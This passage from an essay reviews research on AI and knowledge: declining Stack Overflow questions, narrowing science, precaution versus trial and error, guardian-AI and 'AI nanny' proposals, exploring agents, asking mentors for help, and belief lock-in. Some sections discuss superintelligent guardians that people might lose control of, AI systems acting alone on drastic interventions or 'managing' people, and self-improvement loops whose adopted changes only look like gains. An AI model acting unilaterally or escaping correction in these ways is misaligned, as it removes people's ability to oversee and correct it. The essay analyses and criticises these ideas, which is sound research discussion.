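This would matter little if the site had already answered the missing questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, where AI had the most material to learn from.

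Programmers seem to be asking each other far fewer hard questions too. Han and colleagues conclude that the more difficult knowledge persists, but the figures are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If those shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

The evidence on who is leaving conflicts. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found newer users accounted for most of the decline while experienced users stayed. But a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, reported in The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. If the Auckland study is right, the people most like Robbins's grandmothers are leaving too.

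Posting has held up better in other communities. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects like law and taxes with 90 about hobbies such as knitting. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide a large decline in posts written by people.

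Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as those that earlier studies had blamed on AI. This is a good reason to doubt small estimated declines, but not a decline of 99 percent. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI. Reddit may be more resilient because people go there partly for company.

Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a Stack Overflow executive who argues that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". Old answers are still there, and AI has made them easier to use. But the model is about whether people replace knowledge as it goes out of date. Programmers may be solving as many new problems as ever in private conversations with AI, but other programmers cannot read those solutions, and perhaps only the AI company can learn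 from them.

### Many scientists on the same mountain

Scientists have stronger reasons than programmers to publish what they find, so AI is less likely to make them stop sharing. But it could still lead them to study the same things. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI methods.

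Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure how wide a range of topics the papers covered, Hao and colleagues represented each one as a point in a space where papers on similar topics are close together. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

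The most likely explanation is that AI works best where there is plenty of data. Hao and colleagues compare the result to climbers who all take the same route up the same mountain, when there might be a higher one nearby. Each scientist makes a sensible choice, just as each person in the turnip example does when she uses A.

The study doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and they could cluster together without anyone abandoning other topics. Scientists also chose whether to use AI, so their choice of topic may have led them to AI rather than the reverse. Most of the period studied predates systems like ChatGPT, though the early results for these are similar. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited. That could be true even if their topics narrowed,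 since a thousand papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still be about the same few proteins.

### The case for talking less

If people give up on good ideas because they all see the same discouraging result, sharing fewer results might help. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this in a 2007 article, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In his simulations, scientists repeatedly choose between an established method and a slightly better new one, learning from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Groups took longer to agree when each scientist heard from only two neighbors than when everyone saw all the results, but they more often agreed on the better method.

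This happens because a run of unlucky results can turn a well-connected group against the new method all at once. In a loosely connected group, some scientists don't hear about those results and keep testing the method, and what they find can later persuade the others. Zollman's later work uses the example of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach samples, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

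In the turnip example, suppose ten separate AIs each advise 1,000 people before comparing results. Each has a 43 percent chance of dropping B, but the chance that all ten drop it is about 1 in 4,800. If at least one has kept it, the combined results will show that B is better. The expected loss over a million people falls from about 85,700 batches to about 900. A planned test on 200 people would do even better, and nobody would have to withhold anything.

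Zollman's result is also less general than it sounds. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran simulations of this kind and found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, such as when the methods barely differ or each experiment is small. On easier problems, sharing everything is faster and almost as reliable.

The result appears to contradict Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in whose model pooling more knowledge always makes people better off. But their model has no option B that people can abandon. Everyone who makes an effort learns about the same facts, so sharing the results can only help. In Zollman's simulations, shared results also influence what scientists try next, and if they all stop trying the new method, there are no new results about it to share. Sharing results widely is therefore safer than having everyone act on the same recommendation.

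Another paper by two of the same economists, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence those beliefs. Such feedback can entrench false beliefs. In the model, replacing several specialized systems with a single global one worsened learning about at least one topic. Separate systems help less, though, if developers train them all on the same data.

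### What would settle it

Companies could measure directly how much users lose by getting greedy advice. A company could randomly pick 500 options that its AI had stopped recommending after a few bad results, and offer each to 200 volunteers. If hardly any did better than what the AI now recommends, the problem in the turnip example would be rare in practice. If 50 did better by ten percentage points or more, users would be missing out on a lot. The company would have to retest the apparent winners, since a few of the 500 would look good by luck.

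Measuring how much people reduce their effort is harder. Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying companies that introduce AI at different times, and counting how much their employees contribute to public documentation and shared code before and after. This would show how visible contributions respond to AI, but some of the missing work might have moved to internal documents or private chats, so researchers would need access to those too. They would also have to follow people for years, because professional habits may take a long time to change.

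Kallel and El Louadi think the most telling test is whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they know. In Acemoglu and colleagues' equations, the AI's accuracy stays fixed and only people's decisions get worse, so researchers should measure both accuracy and decisions. They could start with software, because programmers discussed tools released in 2019 at length in public but have barely discussed those released in 2026. If AI systems and the people who use them handle problems with the new tools as well as similar problems with the old ones, the drop in public discussion has probably done little harm. If they do much worse, and the gap does not close as the new tools age, that would be the best evidence yet that good advice reduces the knowledge it depends on.

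## Which mistakes are too costly to learn from, and who judges

If an AI wrongly rejects a method of fermenting turnips, someone can test it again next year. Some errors allow no second test, because they kill the people who would have learned from them or destroy what those people would need to try again. Hardly anyone wants to learn by making errors like these, but people disagree about how many there are and whom to trust to recognize them.

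### Two views of nuclear power

Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote to *American Scientist* to defend his view that refusing all risk is the riskiest policy. In that letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he objects to the demand that nobody try a technology until someone has proved it safe. Such a proof would have to rule out an endless list of imaginable harms. He thinks the steam engine would have failed this test. Early versions of anything are unreliable, and they improve because people find the faults by using them, so a society that allows fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected.

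Wildavsky distinguishes anticipation, which means preventing harm, from resilience, the capacity to recover from it. He wants society to use both, by guarding against the most likely and worst dangers and keeping enough money and variety in reserve to deal with those it failed to foresee. For energy, he recommends several sources, so that if one fails the others can take over.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) turns this into a general theory. Its "rule of sacrifice" holds that the whole stays safe only if its parts take risks. For example, a town keeps good restaurants partly because bad ones close. According to Short's review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can both predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If they have only one of these, he thinks anticipation may do more harm than good.

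The philosopher Robert Goodin took the opposite view of nuclear power in his 1980 article "No Moral Nukes". He argued that trial and error makes sense only if errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them quickly. A reactor accident may be enormous. Radiation from a leak may cause cancers decades later, and the waste stays dangerous for thousands of years.

Small errors become large ones when their effects take a long time to appear. Suppose a million people a year start eating a new preservative that makes one in a thousand of them seriously ill. If the illness appears within a week, about 20,000 people have eaten the preservative by the time doctors see the first cases, and about 20 will fall ill. If it takes ten years to appear, 10 million people have eaten it and 10,000 will fall ill. The preservative is equally harmful in both cases, but people can learn from the error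 with little harm only if the illness appears quickly.

Wildavsky accepted the principle behind Goodin's argument. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. He and Goodin therefore disagreed mostly about whether nuclear power met these conditions.

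| | Favors trial and error | Favors prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | One restaurant closes | A region becomes uninhabitable |
| Time until it shows | A batch spoils within days | Cancers appear after twenty years |
| Repair | The cook changes the recipe | Nobody can bring back the dead |
| Links between trials | Each restaurant fails on its own | One faulty part is in every reactor |
| Knowledge beforehand | Nobody can tell which ideas are bad | People can identify the danger and know a remedy |

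A single entry in the right-hand column can justify prevention if the harm is large and permanent. But the last row shows a limit of prevention, because people cannot write a rule against a danger that nobody has identified. Chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 because they were much safer than the toxic gases then in use. Nobody knew that CFCs would damage the ozone layer until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the chemistry. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

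This history supports Wildavsky's claim that people could not have thought everything out in advance. But Molina and Rowland found the danger mainly through theory, before anyone had discovered the ozone hole. Short similarly objects that people owe much of their improved health to scientific study and careful monitoring, often by governments trying to anticipate harm. He also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms for society as a whole and says little about who suffers the harms. A society may get safer overall without getting safer for the people who live next to the failed experiments.

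An essay from AEI, an American think tank, applies Wildavsky's ideas to AI, especially his "axiom of connectedness", the claim that safety and danger exist in the same things, so people cannot reduce old risks without incurring new ones. For example, slowing AI research might prevent a disaster but also delay a cure for a disease. The axiom is a good reason to consider the harm prevention can do. It does not show that this harm is as large as the harm prevented, and a society that delays a cure by two years can usually still find it.

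### A guardian for civilization

The rule of sacrifice works only if the whole survives the failure of its parts. Existential risks could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that our approach to them "cannot be one of trial-and-error", because there would be no chance to learn from the error.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in 100 million wanted to use such a weapon, about 80 people alive today would want to, and the police would have to stop all of them.

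Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its present condition, in which governments can do little to prevent crimes before they happen or to act together globally. He does not claim that this is true. He considers an extreme remedy in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings for signs of danger, but he warns that such a system could also support a tyranny.

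In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already suggested giving a job like this to an "AI nanny", a machine somewhat smarter than people that would control a worldwide network of surveillance and robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies and delay more powerful AI until people understood it better. Goertzel would program it to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

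Forethought's guardian angel only warns its user, but a later proposal describes a superintelligent "guardian AI" that would predict every existential risk, develop defenses and watch the whole world for threats. Its supporters admit that people might permanently lose control of the system, so they want researchers to make sure first that it shares human goals.

The most serious objection is that building a guardian AI would be the kind of trial it is supposed to prevent. Nobody could test beforehand how a superintelligence would behave once it had power over everyone, or take that power back if it behaved badly. If the guardian had a 10 percent chance of ruining the world, it would have to lower the risk from everything else by more than 10 percentage points to be worth building. It might do so in a very dangerous world, but its supporters would need to be confident about both estimates.

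The guardian would also have to predict technologies that nobody has invented. Experts have made large errors even about devices they designed themselves. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add little to the explosion. A more intelligent system would make fewer such errors, but it would have to avoid them entirely under a policy that allows no second chance.

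Sparrow also objected that the God Machine would dominate even people it never touched, and the same objection applies to a guardian that could enter any laboratory. Many dangers don't require anything so drastic. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, so governments can monitor a small number of facilities. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. A guardian looks necessary only if black balls are both likely and easy to use, and nobody knows whether they are.

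### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

AI systems face a similar problem when they do the exploring. Most guarantees about algorithms that learn by trial and error assume that the algorithm can recover from any error. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that chooses an action, observes the result, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and repeats this forever. They prove that if the agent is guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, in any world a computer could simulate, then with probability 1 it will either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. An agent in a trap can still meet this standard by making the best of the trap. They call the second outcome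 incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer do anything dangerous would have lost much of its ability to do anything.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it is a robot in a chemical plant that opens a certain valve 50 times and then never again. Imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that the 51st opening brings the maximum reward forever. The robot's experience is the same in both worlds, so it leaves the valve closed in both. In the second world, it never does as well as it could, which breaks the guarantee. To keep the guarantee, it has to open the valve again, and the same argument applies however many times it has already done so.

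If each opening has at least a 1 percent chance of blowing up the plant, the robot has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 openings and a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500. Since it never stops opening the valve, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem assumes that the real world never offers nearly perfect rewards that last forever, because the robot could find them and stop exploring. It also assumes that opportunities for disaster keep coming up, and that the chance of disaster each time does not shrink toward zero. The theorem sets no time limit, so the disaster might take a million years. The guarantee also covers worlds that no sensible designer would worry about, including ones where the 51st opening leads to paradise.

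One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Sensible agents accept that they may miss out in this way. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the date will never come and a 25 percent chance that it has already come. It values rewards 10 percent less for each step it has to wait. Trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, which is better than taking the safe action. But if the risky action fails on step 100, the agent is 99 percent sure that it will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent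 gives up.

The theorem implies that telling an AI to "leave nothing untested" is dangerous wherever errors are permanent. The instruction does little harm in the search loops that look for better codes, since a program that crashes can start again. In a chemical plant, somebody has to decide to leave certain options untested and accept that one of them might have been very good.

### Asking someone who knows

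Cohen and colleagues also propose a safer agent, called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore for it. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by watching. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. But it is an idealized agent that considers every world a computer could simulate, and people would have to trust the mentor not to explore recklessly.

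*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent needs to ask for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Because one catastrophe ends everything, the paper multiplies the chances of surviving each round instead of adding up rewards. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each round has a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

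Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 kinds of patient, each with its own safe treatment, and knowing the right treatment for one kind doesn't help with any other. An AI that has asked about 500 kinds has to guess for the other 9,500. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough patients a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

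The second result is more hopeful, but it needs a further assumption, that the mentor's choices follow a pattern simple enough for the agent to learn. Both results also assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let *a* be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and *a*′ the mentor's action in another situation, *x*′. If *S* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in *x*, this means that

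|*S*(*a*) − *S*(*a*′)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a constant. Copying the mentor's answer from a nearly identical case therefore adds very little risk.

The agent learns to predict what the mentor would do, which limits how many wrong actions it takes. It also asks for help whenever a situation is too different from those it has asked about before, which limits how dangerous a wrong action can be. If it takes 20 wrong actions and each adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the total added risk is at most about 0.2 percent. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of decisions grows, both the total added risk and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

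Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that such an agent can also earn almost as much reward as the mentor on average. But it may become independent extremely slowly. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, their upper limit on the number of questions the agent asks in *T* decisions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With *n* = 10 and a million decisions, the limit is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. At that rate, the agent would need about 4 million times as many decisions to halve the share on which it asks. It also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do, and the researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

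These results are about avoidable mistakes, because the mentor already has a good answer, whereas nobody has one in a trial. A biologist can't tell an AI whether a new protein will work as a drug, but she can tell it that a test in a sealed dish won't hurt anyone. Human supervision can therefore make AI-run trials safe as long as somebody can judge the worst outcome without knowing the result. It offers little protection when an experiment is so new that nobody can judge the worst outcome.

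The follow-up study also mentions a kind of learning that its model leaves out. Someone who gets serious but nonfatal food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. Experiences like this, and James Reason's "free lessons", may be the best available evidence about disasters that are too harmful to risk.

### When the preventer is wrong

When an AI takes over a mentor's role in preventing mistakes, its own errors can do far more damage than a mentor's, because many people may rely on the same AI. If a million home cooks each consult a different adviser, and each adviser has a 1 percent chance of recommending a dangerous way to ferment vegetables, about 10,000 cooks will get bad advice. If they all consult the same AI, which also has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1 percent chance that everybody does. The average number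 of cooks who get bad advice is the same, but hospitals that could treat 10,000 cases of food poisoning could not treat a million. The cause would also be harder to find, because no cooks would be using a different method for comparison.

In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky argued that big organizations tend to respond to surprises in a uniform way that is "likely to be as wrong as it is late".

Updating the AI could also make it worse without anyone noticing. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a system that repeatedly tries changes to itself and adopts those that score better on a test. Suppose every proposed change actually makes it 0.5 points worse, but the scores are so noisy that it adopts a change in 40 percent of rounds. Over 100 rounds it will lose 20 points on average, even though every change it adopted looked like an improvement. The example is deliberately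 bleak, since some changes would normally be good, but it shows that a record of steady gains is weak evidence of improvement if it comes from the same scores used to select the changes.

An AI may also prevent the wrong things because it is wrong about what counts as a mistake. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. An AI trained on the psychiatry textbooks of 1960 might have steered gay people away from relationships to protect them, in line with expert opinion. Psychiatrists changed their minds partly because gay people, and researchers such as Evelyn Hooker, showed them healthy people who did not fit the diagnosis. The more people the AI steered away, the less evidence there would have been that it was wrong.

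This is worse than the greedy adviser's error about turnips, which a planned test on 200 people would have revealed. A test would not have helped here, because the AI would have graded the results by the same mistaken standard and counted each gay couple it kept apart as a success.

### How a belief can lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI and its users could become stuck with a false belief together. In its mathematical model, many people estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how long a jar of fermented turnips stays safe. Each person keeps making observations and tells an AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person adjusts her estimate toward it.

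She treats the AI's report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told it. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and becomes too confident. The AI then treats her added confidence as if it were new information and passes it on to everyone, and the process repeats.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much weight each side gives to the other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With *N* − 1 people, the critical value is

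(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

Everyone's estimates approach the truth when the product is below this threshold. Above it, the group reinforces its early beliefs so strongly that later evidence can never outweigh them, and it becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross the threshold. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, the group found the truth in every run when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

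In the theorem, a wrong answer is any answer that is not exactly right, and the theorem does not give the size of the error. If the early observations are numerous and unbiased, the group might become certain that the jar lasts 181 days when it lasts 180. The danger is greater if the early beliefs share a bias, or if the world changes after everyone has stopped responding to new evidence. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI's other sources of knowledge may counteract the loop.

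They also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about four political and social questions. The same model played the authority, which knew only what those people had told it. The people's opinions moved toward one extreme on every question. The simulations show how the process could work in ordinary language, but 100 copies of one model are likely to agree more easily than 100 people.

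Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morals, politics and religion in what people wrote across 837,989 conversations over one year. The trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. But over the whole year, variety rose among users of GPT-3.5 and fell among users of GPT-4. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after the updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

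Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It is based on what people typed, which may differ from what they believed, and a narrower range of topics would not show that anyone had become harder to persuade. The model gives stronger grounds for concern than the data do, and suggests that an AI should keep track of which of its users' opinions came from the AI.

### A humble superintelligence

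In *Humble Superintelligence* (January 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests a different kind of protection. He argues that a superintelligent AI could be humble, cautious and multilateral. It would take seriously the possibility that less intelligent people were right, as a good professor does with students. It would try things on a small scale and wait to see how others reacted. It would seek the approval of people and other AI systems before doing anything disruptive, even if it was sure it knew best.

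His main argument is that if people all act on their own best judgment, everyone becomes "a decider for the world". If a single person can bring about an outcome, it may happen even if 99 percent of people think it would be a mistake. Suppose 20 AI systems independently consider a drastic intervention that would be harmful, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If any of them can act alone, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

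The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of the 20 systems could block a harmless trial, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly raising the alarm, they would block it 64 percent of the time. The better rule depends on which error people can repair, and they can usually run a wrongly blocked trial later but can't undo a catastrophe. Letting a single reviewer stop an experiment therefore makes sense for engineered viruses, where the worst outcome could be permanent and affect everyone, but not for restaurants, where a cook would need 20 reviewers to agree before she could risk her own money.

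Schwitzgebel also imagines a superintelligence inspired by Daoism, which would value people as a nature lover values wild animals. It would let life take its "sometimes painful course" and would not intervene even for people's own good. In the comments, Jared Harris praised the humility but worried that it could slide into preserving people like scenery, or invisibly manipulating them. A later, anonymous comment called the Daoist path dangerous because it would give the AI almost unlimited license to "manage" people. This objection is fair, because a nature lover can manage wild animals without consulting them, and an AI's humility would protect people only if the AI had to listen to them.

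Schwitzgebel says little about how to build a humble AI, or about emergencies. If such an AI saw an engineered virus spreading, it might wait for approval while thousands died, and waiting would then be the irreversible error. If the AI systems it consulted had all been trained in the same way, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

### Tests of an AI's judgment about danger

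The record of past inventions could show whether AI can tell which errors are too costly to learn from. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1970, describe to it 300 products and technologies that were in use by then, and ask which would cause harm that was large, delayed or permanent. If it flagged CFCs and cleared most of the harmless inventions, that would suggest people can anticipate more than Wildavsky thought. If it flagged half the list, his warning about demanding proof of safety would apply to AI too. The list could include only inventions that civilization has survived, so the test would give only indirect evidence about existential risks.

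The proofs about mentors depend on the agent asking when it should. Researchers could test this by hiding dangers among routine tasks in a simulated chemical plant and counting how often the AI carried on without asking. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would need to hide about 3,000 dangers and see no misses. The dangers would also have to be of kinds its developers had not trained it on.

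Lock-in is harder to test because it happens to groups. Qiu and colleagues want AI companies to run randomized experiments, and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. A company could set up 40 separate communities of volunteers, with an AI that keeps learning from its users' opinions in only half of them. After two years, researchers would give everyone strong new evidence on questions that most of them had gotten wrong. If the communities whose AI had learned from them agreed more among themselves but changed their minds just as readily as the others, there would be much less reason to fear lock-in. If they held on to their old answers, an AI that prevents people's mistakes could also be keeping them from discovering the AI's mistakes.

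## Ways to prevent harm and keep the learning

An AI that detects a flaw in a student's work can correct it, hint at it, or wait for her to notice. Education researchers have compared these options for decades, mostly with software much simpler than today's AI.

### How much help to give

Suppose a student believes that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*, because it was prime for the first ten numbers she tried. She is wrong, since *n* = 41 gives 41 × 43. If an AI tells her so, she may not learn how to look for a counterexample. If it stays silent, she could waste an hour, because the formula gives a prime for every number up to 39.

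In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, called this the assistance dilemma. They found good evidence both for giving help and for withholding it, but no theory precise enough to tell a designer when to do which. A year later, Koedinger and three colleagues suggested comparing how much students learn per minute:

(*p* *b*₁ + (1 − *p*) *b*₂) / (*p* *t*₁ + (1 − *p*) *t*₂),

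where *p* is the chance that the student solves the problem, *b*₁ and *t*₁ are what she learns and the time she takes if she succeeds, and *b*₂ and *t*₂ are the same for a failure.

A hint can speed up a beginner's learning but slow a stronger student's. Suppose a student learns 10 units from a success, which takes 5 minutes, and 4 units from a failure followed by a correction, which takes 10 minutes. A hint makes success more likely but reduces what she learns from it to 8 units. If the hint raises a beginner's chance of success from 30 to 70 percent, she goes from learning about 0.7 units a minute to 1.0. A stronger student, whose chance rises only from 90 to 95 percent, learns 1.7 units a minute without the hint and 1.5 with it. These numbers are invented, and a tutor rarely knows the real ones. An AI with a record of the student's work could estimate her chance of success fairly well,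 but only later tests would show what she learned.

Tutoring programs often compromise by offering hints that become more specific on request. The first hint might be a question about whether ten cases can prove a claim about every number, and the next about whether the student can choose *n* so that 41 divides every term. The last hint usually gives the answer, and many students click straight through to it.

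*LLteacher* (Furfaro and Mosciatti, 2025) describes a statistics tutor that gives no such last hint. It has the teacher's solution but is instructed never to reveal it. If a student uses an approximation that may not suit a sample of 20, the tutor asks her to check its assumptions, and she can try again without a penalty. The teacher can read the whole conversation, which discourages cheating but might also make a nervous student less willing to guess. The paper's example conversations are simulated, so they don't show that students learn more from the tutor. The Turkish students who practiced with a tutor of this kind avoided the harm done by a plain chatbot but did no better on the exam than students without AI.

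Another option is to delay the correction. Santosh Mathan and Koedinger tested this in 2005 with a program that taught people to write spreadsheet formulas. One version corrected errors at once. The other let people see their formula produce wrong numbers, and helped only if they failed to fix it. People who used the second version did better on later tests, perhaps because they had practiced noticing errors. But in an earlier study of a programming tutor, students who got immediate corrections finished faster than those who got them later, and did about as well on the test. Delay also requires that the error do no damage in the meantime, so it suits a practice spreadsheet better than a real payroll.

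A designer can ask adults to decide before showing them the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried this in a 2021 experiment in which 199 people replaced ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some people had to choose first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation right away. But the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a company that adds such a step may lose customers to one that doesn't.

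The cook could write down her own estimate of the restaurant's chance of failure before the AI shows her its estimate of 80 percent. This would take her a minute, and if the two estimates were far apart, she and the AI could work out why.

### Questions instead of steering

Unlike a tutor who knows the answer to an exercise, an AI may have no answer to whether the cook should want a restaurant at all. For decisions like this, Koralus proposes an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure that students have considered the main questions and can defend their conclusions, but she does not try to convert them to her own view.

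Koralus aims for what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if she would keep it whichever relevant questions she considered. In his example, he is ordering dinner on an app in a hurry. He would choose fish and vegetables, and would probably stand by that choice on reflection. If the app shows him a large banner about today's most popular dish, he might order that instead for fear of missing out, which is not a reason he would accept if he thought about it.

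A question can also change someone's mind, ideally through reasons she accepts. The AI might ask the cook whether she would still want the restaurant if it survived but left her no free evenings for three years. If she then changes her plan, the judgment is still her own, even though the AI raised the question.

The AI can't ask the user everything, because endless questions would paralyze her. Koralus proposes that it draw on an "inquiry complex", a set of questions that a community has found worth asking. Experienced restaurant owners, for example, presumably have one for leases. Users would choose which communities to learn from, and would own and control their AI. He also wants a very high standard of privacy, since people might not think freely in front of a system that could report on them.

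Koralus admits that questions can manipulate people too. "Have you thought about how your brother will feel when you lose his money?" assumes the user will fail. He says the AI must itself be seeking the truth, but a user would find that hard to verify. Researchers could test for steering by secretly giving different copies of an AI opposite views about the same plan and telling each copy to do nothing but ask questions. If users' conclusions tended to match the view of the copy they had talked to, the questions would be steering them.

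Koralus reports no trial of his design. As an early sign that it could work, he cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent for at least two months. But the researchers had told that AI to persuade people, so it was not acting like his tutor. A 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues is closer to his design. Its 204 participants judged whether the reasoning in a series of statements was sound, and did better when the AI asked them a question about the reasoning than when it gave them the verdict and explained it. They could see the AI's questions while judging, so the experiment doesn't show that they became better at judging alone.

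Questions are a poor way to deliver facts. If the AI knows that the cook can't pay the rent, it should tell her, because making her guess would waste her time and might leave her worse informed.

### Getting someone to try the untested option

Some designs aim to help a group find the better option when each person would do best to stick with the familiar one, as in the turnip example. In 2014, Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry showed that a recommender can sometimes solve this problem by withholding some of its information.

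In a simple version of their idea, two untried fermentation methods each produce a consistent quality, scored from 0 to 10. Method A is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10, and method B anything from 1 to 8. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first person uses A. If everyone can see the result, the second person will try B only if A scored below 4.5. If A scored 6, nobody will try B and learn that it would have scored 8.

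Now suppose a website hides A's score and recommends B to the second person whenever A scored below 8. If A scored more than 8, B cannot beat it. She knows this rule, so when the website recommends B, she can work out that A scored between 0 and 8, or 4 on average. B averages 4.5, so following the recommendation is in her interest. Everyone after her gets whichever method is better.

The second person does worse under this rule, averaging 5.4 instead of the 6.0 she would average if the website told her A's score. Each later person gains about 0.1 on average compared with full disclosure, so the group makes up for her loss after six of them. She still does better than she would without the website, where she would use A and average 5.

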